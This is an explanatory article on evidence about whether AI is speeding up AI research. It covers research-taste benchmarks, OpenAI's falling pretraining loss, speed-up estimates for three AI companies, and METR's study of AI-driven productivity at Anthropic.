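The human experts did no better, so this result is not clear evidence of a limit on quality. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Inventing something may take longer than these tasks allow. METR estimates that each 1% improvement on NanoGPT took about eight times as much effort when the change was original as when contributors copied it from elsewhere.

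TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose what to work on. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a benchmark called TASTE that comes closer to testing this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to predict which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and models do worse. However, the researchers who set the answers had discussed their judgements and adjusted them, which the models had no chance to do. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, and the reply confirmed that human agreement was no better than chance before the discussions. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that people have better taste than models.

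### Falling pretraining loss

Other measurements track the result of this work, which is how fast AI models improve. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

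Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives the more specific explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of research. It could then improve quickly by using computing power it hadn't yet exploited.

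The earlier data support this. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. At the recent rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and late November. If that drop also includes two years of delayed progress, the loss fell by an average of about 0.044 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

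The measure itself also has problems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss therefore misses much of the progress OpenAI made with reasoning models while its pretraining stalled.

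### Speed-ups at three companies

Benchmark indexes cover all stages of training, but the leading companies' results differ widely.

| Company | Comparison | Change in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own capability index since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year on its version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024 | 1.2 times |
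| Google DeepMind | The company's own assessment in October 2026 | No significant speed-up |

In METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gave these answers little weight because people answered informal polls with little thought, and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

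The 1.9 figure may also overstate the lasting change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that the data fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Naam adds that some of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but this doesn't rule out more staff or more compute for experiments.

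### Separating the causes

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers give some indication of whether progress sped up because agents worked faster, because there were more of them or because they had better ideas. A loss curve or a benchmark index can't separate these causes. In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), researchers credit people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and say that AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers describe developing some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credits it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credit people with every idea they name. Several also say that agents lack research taste.

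More coding labour alone could explain OpenAI's figures. If growing compute provides half of AI progress, software has to improve about 1.34 times as fast to make total progress 1.17 times as fast (16.4 divided by 14). With the values used earlier for the AI Futures Model, that requires about five times as much coding labour and no improvement in research taste. For each researcher, OpenAI's agents already run for 5.7 times the length of a human workday, although an hour of their work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

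Anthropic's speed-up is harder to explain this way. With the same values, the share estimated to come from AI would require about 220 times as much coding labour, yet the company's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If so, either faster coding helps much more than those values imply, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR estimates. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might settle this, but McCandlish says publishing it could show competitors how to speed up too.
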